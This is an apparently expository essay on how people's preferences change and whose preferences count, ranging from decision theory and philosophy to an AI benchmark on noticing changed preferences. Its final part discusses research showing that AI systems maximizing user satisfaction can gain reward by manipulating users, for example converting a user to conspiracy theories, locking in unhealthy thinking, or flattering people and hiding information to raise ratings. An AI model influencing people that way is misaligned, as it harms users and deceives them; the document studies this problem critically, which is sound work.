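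Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Fairly weak assumptions rule out the extreme cases. If we assume that people usually eat because they want to, we can rule out the anti-rational hunter. We can rule out the indifferent hunter by assuming that he would act differently if his wants were different.

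Psychology can narrow the choice further. Other researchers have built programs that infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. But sensible people disagree about less extreme cases. Americans and Indians tend to explain the same behaviour differently, and in one study people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. The assumptions are enough to conclude that the hunter wants to eat, but they may not be enough to tell whether a man who keeps hunting on a bad knee is being foolish or loves hunting.

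The same problem affects any claim that a preference has changed. If the hunter's behaviour changes and we assume that his planner stayed the same, his rewards must have changed. If we assume instead that his rewards stayed the same, he must be deciding differently, perhaps because he has become forgetful. His behaviour fits both explanations, so we need other evidence, such as a memory test.

### When choices change later preferences

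Economists often model changing tastes with dynamic random utility. A person's tastes vary over time in ways that an observer can't see, and past choices are evidence of those tastes but don't affect them. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, adds a feedback loop:

tastes → choices → what observers infer about tastes → later tastes

Observers infer a probability distribution, which can affect both how much people value an option now and how their tastes develop. In Pramanik's example of a financial market, investors see what others are trading, infer how those traders feel about risk, and become more or less willing to take risks themselves.

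Suppose that each season, every village man's enjoyment of hunting moves a tenth of the way towards what he thinks is typical. If the men infer from sales at the shop that the typical enjoyment is −5, the hunter's enjoyment falls from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 in the first season, and to −0.14 in the second.

Dynamic random utility also predicts that people who bought meat last month are more likely to buy it this month, because last month's buyers are mostly people who like buying it. This pattern alone therefore can't distinguish the two theories. Pramanik proves that no dynamic random utility model can produce choices that show the feedback. The theories are equivalent only if the inferred distribution affects neither what people choose now nor how they behave later.

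To look for the feedback, researchers could put up a board in a random half of villages showing how many people bought meat each day. If past choices only reveal tastes, the board should have no effect on later choices. If it does, we would still have to rule out ordinary learning, since people may infer from a high count that the meat is good. Letting everyone try the meat beforehand would help.

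Choices can also change preferences more directly. *On the stability of preferences*, a study of entrepreneurs, found that becoming self-employed was followed by a large increase in people's willingness to take risks. If self-employment caused the increase, researchers who treat attitudes to risk as fixed may have cause and effect backwards when they find that entrepreneurs are more willing to take risks. Pramanik's feedback would explain the increase only if the increase depended on what people inferred from one another's choices.

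### How well AI assistants notice a change

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, tested whether AI models notice that a user's preferences have changed. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice. When the user tells the model about the new job, they don't mention the new preference. The model later has to choose which of five replies suits the user best. If the preference has changed, one of the five fits the old preference.

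The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent of the 4,245 questions right, and ten did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores this low are possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent if they had spread their errors evenly. All 25 were less accurate about changed preferences than unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average, so most of their difficulty was not specific to change.

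Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra got 28.5 per cent right and Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5 per cent. Neither did better when given only the relevant conversations, so finding the right passage was not the main problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Search tools didn't help the older models either, partly because a conversation about a new job may not resemble a later question about how to give advice.

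It is unclear how well anyone could do on some of the questions. The correct answers are the preferences the researchers' software assigned to the simulated users, and no such record exists for real people. When human judges saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 87 per cent of 60 cases.

To make the simulation realistic, the researchers also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Each person named six preferences that a planned event might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale before the event and about two weeks after it. After 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of this may be noise, since ratings can move without any event. The participants rated 52 everyday preferences in every survey, so one could check how often ratings unrelated to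 the event moved as far. Even if all these changes were real, an assistant that assumed a new preference after every event would usually be wrong.

### A checklist for declaring a change real

1. Ask the same question twice in one sitting to measure the noise. A later difference should be larger than that.
2. Include a question with an obviously better answer, to check that the person understands and is paying attention.
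3. Make sure that the person's information, options, bodily state and skills are the same as before, or allow for the differences.
4. Repeat the measurement on several later days, far enough apart that one cold or bad mood can't explain them all.
5. Use the same measure before and after, and then see whether a different kind of measure shows the change too.
6. After a shock, compare the person with similar people who did not experience it, using measurements from before the shock for both.
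7. Ask the person what has changed and why, preferably when they are neither hungry nor full, to limit projection bias.
8. Write down what you are assuming about the person's mistakes, and see whether another reasonable assumption would let you explain the behaviour without a new preference.
9. Use the supposed new preference to predict a choice you haven't seen yet, such as whether the hunter will accept the free lift to the woods.

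## Deciding which of a person's preferences count

A cousin offers the hunter a flat and a job in town. The hunter currently values life in the bush at 8 and life in town at 3. But he has seen friends make the same move, and he correctly expects that after some years in town he would value life there at 9 and life in the bush at 2. These numbers measure whole ways of life, so they are not on the same scale as his daily totals for hunting and buying.

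| | Bush life | Town life |
|---|---|---|
| The hunter-self, who exists now | 8 | 3 |
| The town-self, who will exist only if he moves | 2 | 9 |

Suppose a person choosing between two lives has all the facts, and his tastes really would change with his choice. He will be content with either life once he has chosen it. We still don't know which life is better for him, because he would prefer whichever one he had chosen.

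### Present preferences or later ones

Strohmaier and Messerli report that the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks the answer is easy. He thinks people should maximize expected utility using their current beliefs and utilities, so the hunter should stay. On his view, someone who expects to want the opposite of what they want today should even try to stop their later self from getting it. One defence of this view is that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends, and a person has no reason to pursue an end they don't yet have.

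A milder defence is that present preferences already take account of later ones. Someone who expects to prefer fishing to working at 65 usually wants to save for retirement now, so counting the later preference separately would count it twice. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people sometimes disagree with their future selves. A worker might resent the idle man he expects to become, and save less so that he will have to keep working. If only present preferences count, the older man has no grounds for complaint, which is hard to accept.

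We could instead use the preferences the person will have when the outcome arrives. Parents do this when they make a reluctant child learn to swim because they expect the adult to be glad of it. By this rule, the hunter should move, since 9 is more than 8. But the rule also justifies any change that leaves a person satisfied enough. If a drug would make him value sitting in an empty room at 10, the rule implies that he should take it, and that secretly giving it to him would benefit him.

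Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes counting only those choices that people, at the time of the evaluation, would want themselves to repeat. This works well for the office workers who chose fruit a week ahead and then switched to something unhealthy, since we can ignore the switch if they would not want to repeat it. But for the hunter, the result depends on when we apply the rule, because today he would not want himself to move, but ten years after moving he would gladly do it again.

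Governments face the same difficulty when their policies affect what people like. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) discuss evidence that influences on people's travel preferences can last after they move. Building tramways in a city may therefore lead its residents to like trams. If drivers give up their cars to cut emissions, the loss to them is large by their present preferences but smaller by the ones they will have later. The best carbon tax rate therefore also depends on which preferences the government uses.

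### The nobleman who tied his own hands

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

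The wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking her to break it cannot release her from it. Parfit thinks this is understandable. He holds that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character. This connection comes in degrees, so we can sometimes talk about a later self almost as if he were someone else.

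However, this argument also works against the young man. The estates will belong to the older man, so if the two are different people, the young man is giving away someone else's inheritance. If they are the same person, it is unclear why the promise should still hold after he changes his mind.

We may also sympathize with the young man because of what he wants rather than when he wants it. Suppose a callous young nobleman makes his wife promise never to let him give the peasants anything, and he develops a conscience at fifty. Few people would want her to hold him to it. The original case is therefore weak evidence that earlier preferences are a better guide to a person's own good. That case is more relevant to the hunter if he sees life in the bush as an ideal and his town self as a corruption of who he is, rather than just a man with different tastes.

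### If he knew what town was like

Another common proposal is to count the preferences a person would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. This deals with simple errors, as when a man refuses to move to a town because he wrongly believes its water is poisoned. It is less clear what to do when there is no error. *The view from manywhere* describes a diner who, on a rainy day and just after having a paper rejected, orders a dessert because it looks good on the counter. The order doesn't rest on any false belief, but it may not be good evidence of what is best for the diner.

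The economist Robert Sugden objects that this proposal assumes an "inner rational agent" whose preferences would be consistent and stable without the person's mistakes. Psychology gives us little reason to believe that people contain such an agent. Thoma (2020) points out that we can judge people's interests by their own standards without assuming one, because the ideal of avoiding paternalism doesn't specify which of a person's attitudes make up those interests. Those attitudes need not form a single consistent ranking of options.

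In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, nobody can have informed preferences in advance. These choices lead to experiences that teach a person what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and that also change the person's core preferences. The main example is having a first child, and others include going to war and receiving a cochlear implant.

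To calculate the expected utility of having a child, prospective parents would have to assign a utility to each possible outcome. Paul thinks people normally do this by imagining themselves in each situation, and that this method fails when the experience is unlike anything they know. Statistics about other parents are too coarse to show how these particular people will find it. Even if science could tell them, Paul thinks choosing on that basis would be inauthentic, because they would not have grasped for themselves what they were choosing. But people don't need to imagine some experiences, such as having a leg amputated without anaesthetic, to know that they would be awful.

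Paul's solution is to consider whether people want to find out what an outcome is like. People who have never tried durian can't know whether they will like the taste, but they can know whether they want to find out. Paul calls the value of finding out revelatory value, and prospective parents can base their choice on it. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this solution conflicts with Paul's own account of authenticity, which requires people to imagine the outcome of an authentic choice. People can decide whether they want to discover something without imagining it.

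Many critics deny that there is a problem to solve. We can learn that an experience is good without learning what it is like, just as we can learn from a friend that durian is worth eating without learning how it tastes. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their own future happiness no more often for transformative experiences than for ordinary ones. If so, people are fairly bad at predicting how most things will feel, and parenthood is not a special case.

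Other considerations may also outweigh the unknown one. Reuter and Messerli suppose that someone gives a weight of 0.4 to whether their partner wants a child, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what parenthood will be like. The partner wants a child, and money favours neither choice. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, however bad the experience. Not having one scores at most 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.425. When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much such things mattered to them, they usually gave the experience a low enough weight for the other considerations to decide the choice. Chituc and colleagues got similar answers but think people give the experience a low weight because it is hard to evaluate, not because they don't care about it.

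The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that we can treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. Suppose the hunter is no longer sure how he would change, and learns that 80 per cent of the hunters who moved to town came to value life there at 9, while the rest still value it at 3. His expected value for town life is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, slightly less than the 8 he gets in the bush, so he should stay even if only his later preferences count. A failure rate of 20 per cent is plausible, since about a fifth of parents regret having had children, according to research that Strohmaier and Messerli cite. But the hunters who moved were probably already keener on town life than he is, so his chance of coming to value it at 9 may be lower than 80 per cent.

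These replies show that people can often find out roughly what they would come to prefer. But knowing this doesn't help the hunter choose between his two selves, because he can know everything about town life, including that he would come to love it, and still value it at 3.

The hunter might ask himself whether he would rather be the man he is now or his town-self. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends relying on such higher-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. They seem to give the right answer for Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug but wishes that he didn't. But it is not obvious that they should always take priority. Many people want to become the sort of person who loves family life, yet parents' satisfaction with their lives is lower on average for several years after a birth. Higher-order preferences can also change. The hunter may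 be glad today that he doesn't like towns, while his town-self may be just as glad to like them.

### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes a compromise. We treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision, and score each option by a weighted average of their utilities:

score of an option = Σ (weight of each self × that self's utility for the option)

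The weights add up to 1. Only the selves who would exist if the person chose the option have a say in its score.

If the hunter stays, he remains as he is, so every self values his life at 8 and the score is 8 whatever the weights. If he moves, his present self values the result at 3 and his town-self values it at 9. Writing *w* for the weight on the present self, we get

score of moving = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

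This is more than 8 only if *w* is below 1/6, so giving his present self a fifth of the total weight is enough to keep him in the bush.

One simple way to set the weights is to count every year equally. If he has forty years left and would need five to acquire a taste for town life, the hunter-self gets 5/40 = 1/8 of the weight and he should move. If he would need ten years, the hunter-self gets 1/4 of the weight and he should stay.

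Excluding the town-self's preferences from the score for staying makes a big difference. If they counted, his value of 2 for bush life would lower that score to 2 + 6*w*, and moving would score higher whenever *w* was below 7/12. Pettigrew's rule is sensible here, because if the hunter stays, no town-self will ever exist to be disappointed.

The more serious problem is that these calculations put the two selves' utilities on one scale. We could double the town-self's numbers, or add 5 to them, and they would represent the same preferences.

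| The town-self's numbers | Value of town life to him | Score of moving | Moving wins if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 9 | 9 − 6w | 1/6 |
| Doubled | 18 | 18 − 15w | 2/3 |
| Raised by 5 | 14 | 14 − 11w | 6/11 |

Adding a constant matters here because the town-self judges only one of the options. If the same selves judged both, both scores would rise by the same amount and the constant would make no difference.

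To use the method, we need to know how much the town-self cares about town life compared with how much the hunter-self cares about the bush. Isaacs raises a similar objection to averaging the utilities of different parents. Pettigrew thinks the comparison is easier within one life, because a person's future self will know far more about the mind of his past self than about even a close friend's. We could also assume that something, such as avoiding toothache, matters equally to both selves, and ask how many days of toothache each would accept to keep his way of life. No choice could show that this assumption is true. Economists make the same kind of assumption when they assume that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world.

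A single self with a strong preference can also decide the result. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Anne, who is choosing between having a child and travelling. Her past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Her present self prefers travelling by 2 to 1 and the others prefer a child by 2 to 1, so travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If half of the future weight goes to another possible self, who values a child at 5, the child wins by 1.85 to 1.6, though Anne's present self still prefers to travel and still has most of the weight.

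Pettigrew thinks there are few strict rules for weighting a person's past, present and future selves, but he offers some reasons to give a self more weight. A past self may have made sacrifices that benefit the present one. Selves who share more memories and beliefs with the present self also deserve more weight, so it can be reasonable to discount the distant future. The same is true of selves who share more of the present self's values. A student who despises money but studies business, because he expects to care about money later, will feel alienated from his own life.

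The last of these reasons favours staying put. The more a move would change the hunter, the less he has in common with the town-self, and the less the town-self's preferences count. That seems right if the change would corrupt him, but it also counts against changes that would simply open up a new kind of life.

Counting past selves raises further difficulties. Suppose the hunter longed for town life as a boy, valuing it at 10 and bush life at 2. With Anne's weights, staying scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 and moving scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. He should stay, but counting the boy's preferences narrows the gap, and the hunter may not remember them accurately. Strohmaier and Messerli note that mothers often remember that childbirth hurt but can't recall how the pain felt. They still find the weighted average more promising than relying on present or higher-order preferences alone.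 People who use it must at least state how much each self counts, but choosing those weights already makes much of the decision, and decision theory alone can't tell them whether the weights are right.

### Sour grapes and lost land

So far the hunter has been free to refuse the change, but people also lose their taste for things because they can't have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox to show why this is a problem for anyone who measures welfare by preferences. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't reach them, yet if we go by his preferences, he seems to lose nothing by going without them.

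Elster objects to preference changes that people don't intend. He has no objection to someone deliberately training themselves to want what they can get. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning, and suggests a test much like closing and reopening the shop. Suppose a man who prefers the bush has to move to town, comes to prefer it, and then prefers the bush again when he has to move back. He is probably just adapting. If he has tried both and his preference stays the same wherever he lives, he has probably learned which he likes.

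Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with people who have adapted to severe deprivation. Sen cites a survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, though widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and did not seem to think this was wrong until a government programme encouraged them to. A planner who relied on these women's stated preferences would have sent the water elsewhere.

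Both conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly and move about safely. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises a related worry about governments that judge policies by how satisfied people say they are. Institutions can shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives, so a policy might raise reported satisfaction just by lowering those aspirations.

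Some preferences that have adapted to what is possible can still be trusted. Someone who is too short for professional basketball and comes to prefer running has not deceived themselves. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The runner can admit that height strongly influenced the preference and still be happy to have it. The fox in Aesop's fable, who calls the grapes he can't reach sour, would have to admit that he doesn't know how they taste. The test is less reliable for people whose deprivation has also affected how they appraise their preferences. For example, a woman who has always heard that women should eat last may, on reflection, approve of wanting to eat last.

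Compare two men who have both stopped wanting to hunt. The first is the hunter with his usual numbers, who switched to buying food at the shop when it opened. After years without practice, he finds hunting boring (an enjoyment of −5). The second man used to love hunting (an enjoyment of 5), so a day of it was worth 11 to him and he kept hunting after the shop opened. Then a mining company fenced off his land, so he had to buy his food, and eventually he found hunting boring too.

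| | Hunting, by his old tastes | Hunting, by his new tastes | Buying, by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped because food was plentiful | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Stopped because he lost his land | 11 | 1 | 9 |

The two men now have the same tastes and do the same things each day. But the first man is better off buying whether we judge by his old tastes or his new ones, so we don't have to decide which ones count. We do have to decide for the second man, because he loses 2 a day judged by his old tastes and nothing judged by his new ones.

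The shop caused the first man's change, so an external cause can't be what makes the second case worse. It matters more that the first man can still hunt. If his boredom wore off, he would go hunting and we would find out, whereas the second man can't show us that he has changed his mind. We could apply Elster's test by taking down the fence. We could also tell the second man how he lost interest and ask whether he minds.

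His answer matters for how we should treat him now, because giving him a rifle would not help him if he really is bored by hunting. But his answer doesn't settle what the company owes him. If the company could base compensation on his present tastes, it would have a reason to delay paying until he stopped caring. And the fence left him worse off by his old tastes and no better off by his new ones.

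### Choosing what to like

Elster's fox doesn't notice what is happening to him. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, instead model people who decide what to like. In each period, a person chooses an act and also a worldview for the next period, which determines how much they will enjoy things. They can also choose a mixture of worldviews. They value each future period at

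(1 − λ) × its value by the worldview they will have then + λ × its value by the worldview they have now

A person with a low λ has a flexible mindset and cares mostly about how things will seem at the time. If the hunter adopts the town worldview and moves, each future year is worth 9(1 − λ) + 3λ = 9 − 6λ to him, compared with 8 if he stays. This is the same formula as Pettigrew's, so he again moves only if λ, the weight on his present outlook, is below one sixth. But Pettigrew's weights are about how people ought to choose, while λ describes how a particular person does choose.

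The model has an implication for the man who lost his land. In an appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough ban on one of two acts makes people adopt the worldview that favours the other. They adopt it at the start and keep it after the ban ends.

Suppose the hunter has a λ of ½ and counts each year 90 per cent as much as the year before. The government closes the bush, so everyone has to live in town. If he converts to the town worldview, every year is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 3 = 6 to him. If he holds out, each year is worth 3 during the closure and 8 after it. Leaving aside partial changes of worldview, his discounted average from holding out is 6.3 if the closure lasts four years and 5.95 if it lasts five. He will therefore keep his worldview through a four-year closure and return to the bush afterwards, but he will convert for life if the closure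 lasts five years. A tax or subsidy large enough to force the same behaviour has the same effect.

Bernheim and colleagues also consider people who can choose how flexible to be. Suppose one worldview makes everything more enjoyable but would eventually lead a person to act differently. Someone in this position who wants to keep acting as they do now for another period will make their next self as inflexible as possible. The young nobleman used a legal document in much the same way.

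Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with inflexible mindsets would end up with a single, unmixed worldview. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, shows that this conjecture can fail when there is a compromise that is worth the same under every worldview. Suppose a man can live in the bush, in town, or in a hamlet at the edge of the forest. On a new scale, the hamlet is worth 0 under either worldview, and each of the other two lives is worth 1 under the worldview that favours it and −3 under the other.

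A man who is torn equally between the worldviews values both the bush and the town at −1, so he lives in the hamlet. If he converted to either worldview and lived accordingly, each year would be worth (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ to him. If λ is below ½, this is more than 0 and he converts at once. If λ is above ½, he stays in the hamlet with mixed feelings forever, even though he could choose either worldview without penalty and would never regret it.

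This result depends on an exact tie. Liu proves that if the model has an equilibrium and every option anyone might choose has a single worldview that values it most, people always end up with an unmixed worldview. But this can take a very long time. Suppose λ is 0.9, the man counts each year 95 per cent as much as the one before, and we break the tie by changing the values in the example by no more than a thousandth. If he doesn't choose at random, Liu's bound implies that he will stay in the hamlet for at least 59 years before he leaves. An observer could watch him for most of his life and wrongly conclude that his way of life was settled.

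Liu also proves that a discounted average of the utility people experience never falls as they move through their chosen worldviews. Liu warns against concluding from this that they keep getting better off, because the result applies to one person along one path and doesn't rank policies that lead to different worldviews. The hunter who converts during the five-year closure goes from a life he values at 8 to one he values at 9, but by his earlier worldview, the new life is worth 3.

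We could use the person's own formula as the standard of welfare, which would again make welfare a weighted combination, with λ as the weight on the present self. But the formula's result depends on his worldview when he applies it. Before the closure, the hunter values future town life at 6 a year, less than the 8 he would have had in the bush. Afterwards, as a converted townsman, he values it at 9.

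Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* takes a more cautious approach to welfare, which doesn't assume people have one set of true preferences behind their choices. It sets aside choices people make because they misunderstand their options, and respects the rest. One option is then better for someone than another if they would never choose the second when the first was available. By this standard, a warm flat in town is better for the hunter than a cold one, because he would choose it both before and after converting. But the standard can't rank the bush against the town, because he would choose the bush before converting and the town afterwards.

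## Helping someone whose preferences your help may change

The cousin who offered the hunter a flat wants to help him, but accepting the offer would gradually change the hunter's preferences. You can satisfy someone's preferences by changing their circumstances or by changing the preferences themselves. A cousin would probably notice the difference, but a machine rewarded only for how satisfied people are has no incentive to favour either method.

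### A model with changing rewards

Researchers usually describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, acts, transition probabilities and reward function that we met in reinforcement learning. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

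1. A set of states of the world, *s*.
2. A set of cognitive states, θ. A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects how they evaluate the helper's acts, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
3. A set of acts, *a*, that the helper can take.
4. A transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that an act leads to a particular new state and new cognitive state.
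5. A reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state.

Each reward function also covers periods when the person is in a different cognitive state. The hunter now rates a year in town at 3, even if his later self would rate that same year at 9. Methods that combine behaviour from several environments can't represent this disagreement because they assume one reward function throughout.

If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the helper can follow it. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous when there is no such policy.

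Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next period, and he goes back to normal if the system stops showing them.

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob currently wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the system to always show it to him. Because these preferences conflict, the process is normatively ambiguous.

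### Why it pays to convert Bob

Suppose we tell the system to maximize Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Over *H* periods, leaving Bob alone yields 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 in the first period, when he still hates them, and 100 in every later period, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

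| Periods | Leave Bob alone | Convert him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob increases the system's total reward if it plans at least three periods ahead. With his current preferences, Bob would value those ten periods at −1,000. The system can manipulate him without being programmed to, because his preferences are part of the environment that affects its reward. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

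They also prove a more general result for a one-way change between two cognitive states. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a helper that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change as long as it plans far enough ahead, because the gains in later periods will eventually outweigh any initial loss of reward.

For example, suppose the hunter would need five years to acquire a taste for town. Over H years, moving is worth 5 × 3 + 9(H − 5) = 9H − 30 and staying is worth 8H, so the helper should move him if he has more than 30 years left. Pettigrew's weighted average gives the same answer if every year counts equally.

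One could object that if Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first loss would be much larger than 100. Carroll and colleagues reply that we can't let Bob raise his numbers to protect himself from conversion unless his other self can raise its numbers too, and then neither has a reason to stop. The objective also requires both selves' numbers to be on one scale, which is as hard to establish for Bob as it was for the hunter.

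### Holding on to the first preferences

One alternative is to judge every period by the preferences the person had at the start. The system then leaves Bob alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it keeps showing him conspiracy content, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

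Lock-in can also affect someone who would have changed without outside pressure. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging these ways of thinking, which he would otherwise have come to question.

Fixing the initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. It has done well by his original preferences, even though he comes to hate his life and values each period at −10.

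### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others. The table applies all eight to Bob, who has ten periods to go, and to the hunter, who has forty years left and needs five to adapt to town. It assumes that the hunter would stay as he is if nobody helped him move.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | The hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Convert | Move (330 against 320) |
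| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert | Move (360 against 320) |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Stay (320 against 120) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the helper | Leave alone | Stay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the helper must not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Stay |
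| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one period ahead | Leave alone | Stay |
| Privileged reward | Those that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Leave alone | Stay |

The final reward gives the helper the most freedom to influence people. The system benefits from converting Bob even with only one period, because it gets its score after he has changed. Chatbot developers often train their models on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues consider this similar, because a chatbot can improve its rating by flattering the person or hiding information.

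The natural shifts objective avoids the worst effects of lock-in because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But it ignores any improvement that only the helper could bring about. It also gives the wrong result for Derek, whose ambition would have persisted if the machine had left him alone, so the machine still pushes him into poetry.

The myopic objective rules out plans whose rewards come later, such as converting Bob, but it still permits influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gives users a moment's pleasure but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps serving it because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Still, we can't make a system safe just by shortening or lengthening its horizon. A longer horizon lets the system account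 for some delayed harms, but it also gives the system time to carry out slower kinds of manipulation and benefit from them.

The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right preferences, but it doesn't help the designer work out which ones are right. A designer who picked Derek's ambition would make him miserable.

The constrained objective prevents all influence on a person's preferences, including a good teacher's. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

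ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to permit some influence. A policy passes if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as having no helper. The helper must choose a passing policy that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. If the hunter were moving to town anyway, the helper could find him the warm flat that both his selves would choose. But it couldn't persuade him to move, because his present self values forty years in town at 120 and forty in the bush at 320.

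Doing nothing always passes this test and is often the only policy that does. Counting more selves makes this more likely, since each of them can veto a policy. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they compare either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. They don't prove this for every possible objective, but a general-purpose objective ought to handle examples as simple as theirs.

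### Making preferences part of the state

Economists account for hunger by letting utility depend on the state of the body. It seems we could treat changing preferences the same way, by adding the person's cognitive state to the description of the world and using one fixed reward function.

This works for hunger because the hungry man and the full man agree that he should eat when he is hungry. But Bob's two selves disagree about the same situation. If the system shows him conspiracy theories after he has become a conspiracy theorist, we still have to decide whether to record that as 100 or −100. If we record his opinion at the time, we have chosen the real-time reward. Otherwise, we still need to choose something else.

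Carroll and colleagues prove that we can rewrite any of these ways of scoring a life as a fixed reward function, as long as the state includes the person's whole history. But we decide which preferences count when we choose a way of scoring, so we can't use the resulting function to decide that.

We can't settle the question from the payoffs either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and lying on the sofa, scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise.

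| | Trainer leaves Diana alone | Trainer nudges her |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Value to Diana when energized | −100 | 100 |

The numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, and the nudge changes Diana's preferences just as the conspiracy theories changed his. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the payoffs and the way preferences change can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that in practice we could get people to tell us everything relevant and express it as rewards.

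### Judging how the change happens

In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, Nora Ammann proposes distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's values, a distinction missing from the payoffs. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are better.

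Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and he could stop whenever he liked. Another joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to the second change. Ammann suggests that the main difference is how far people direct the process themselves, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. The case is less clear when a recommender system shows someone one jazz video after another until they are obsessed.

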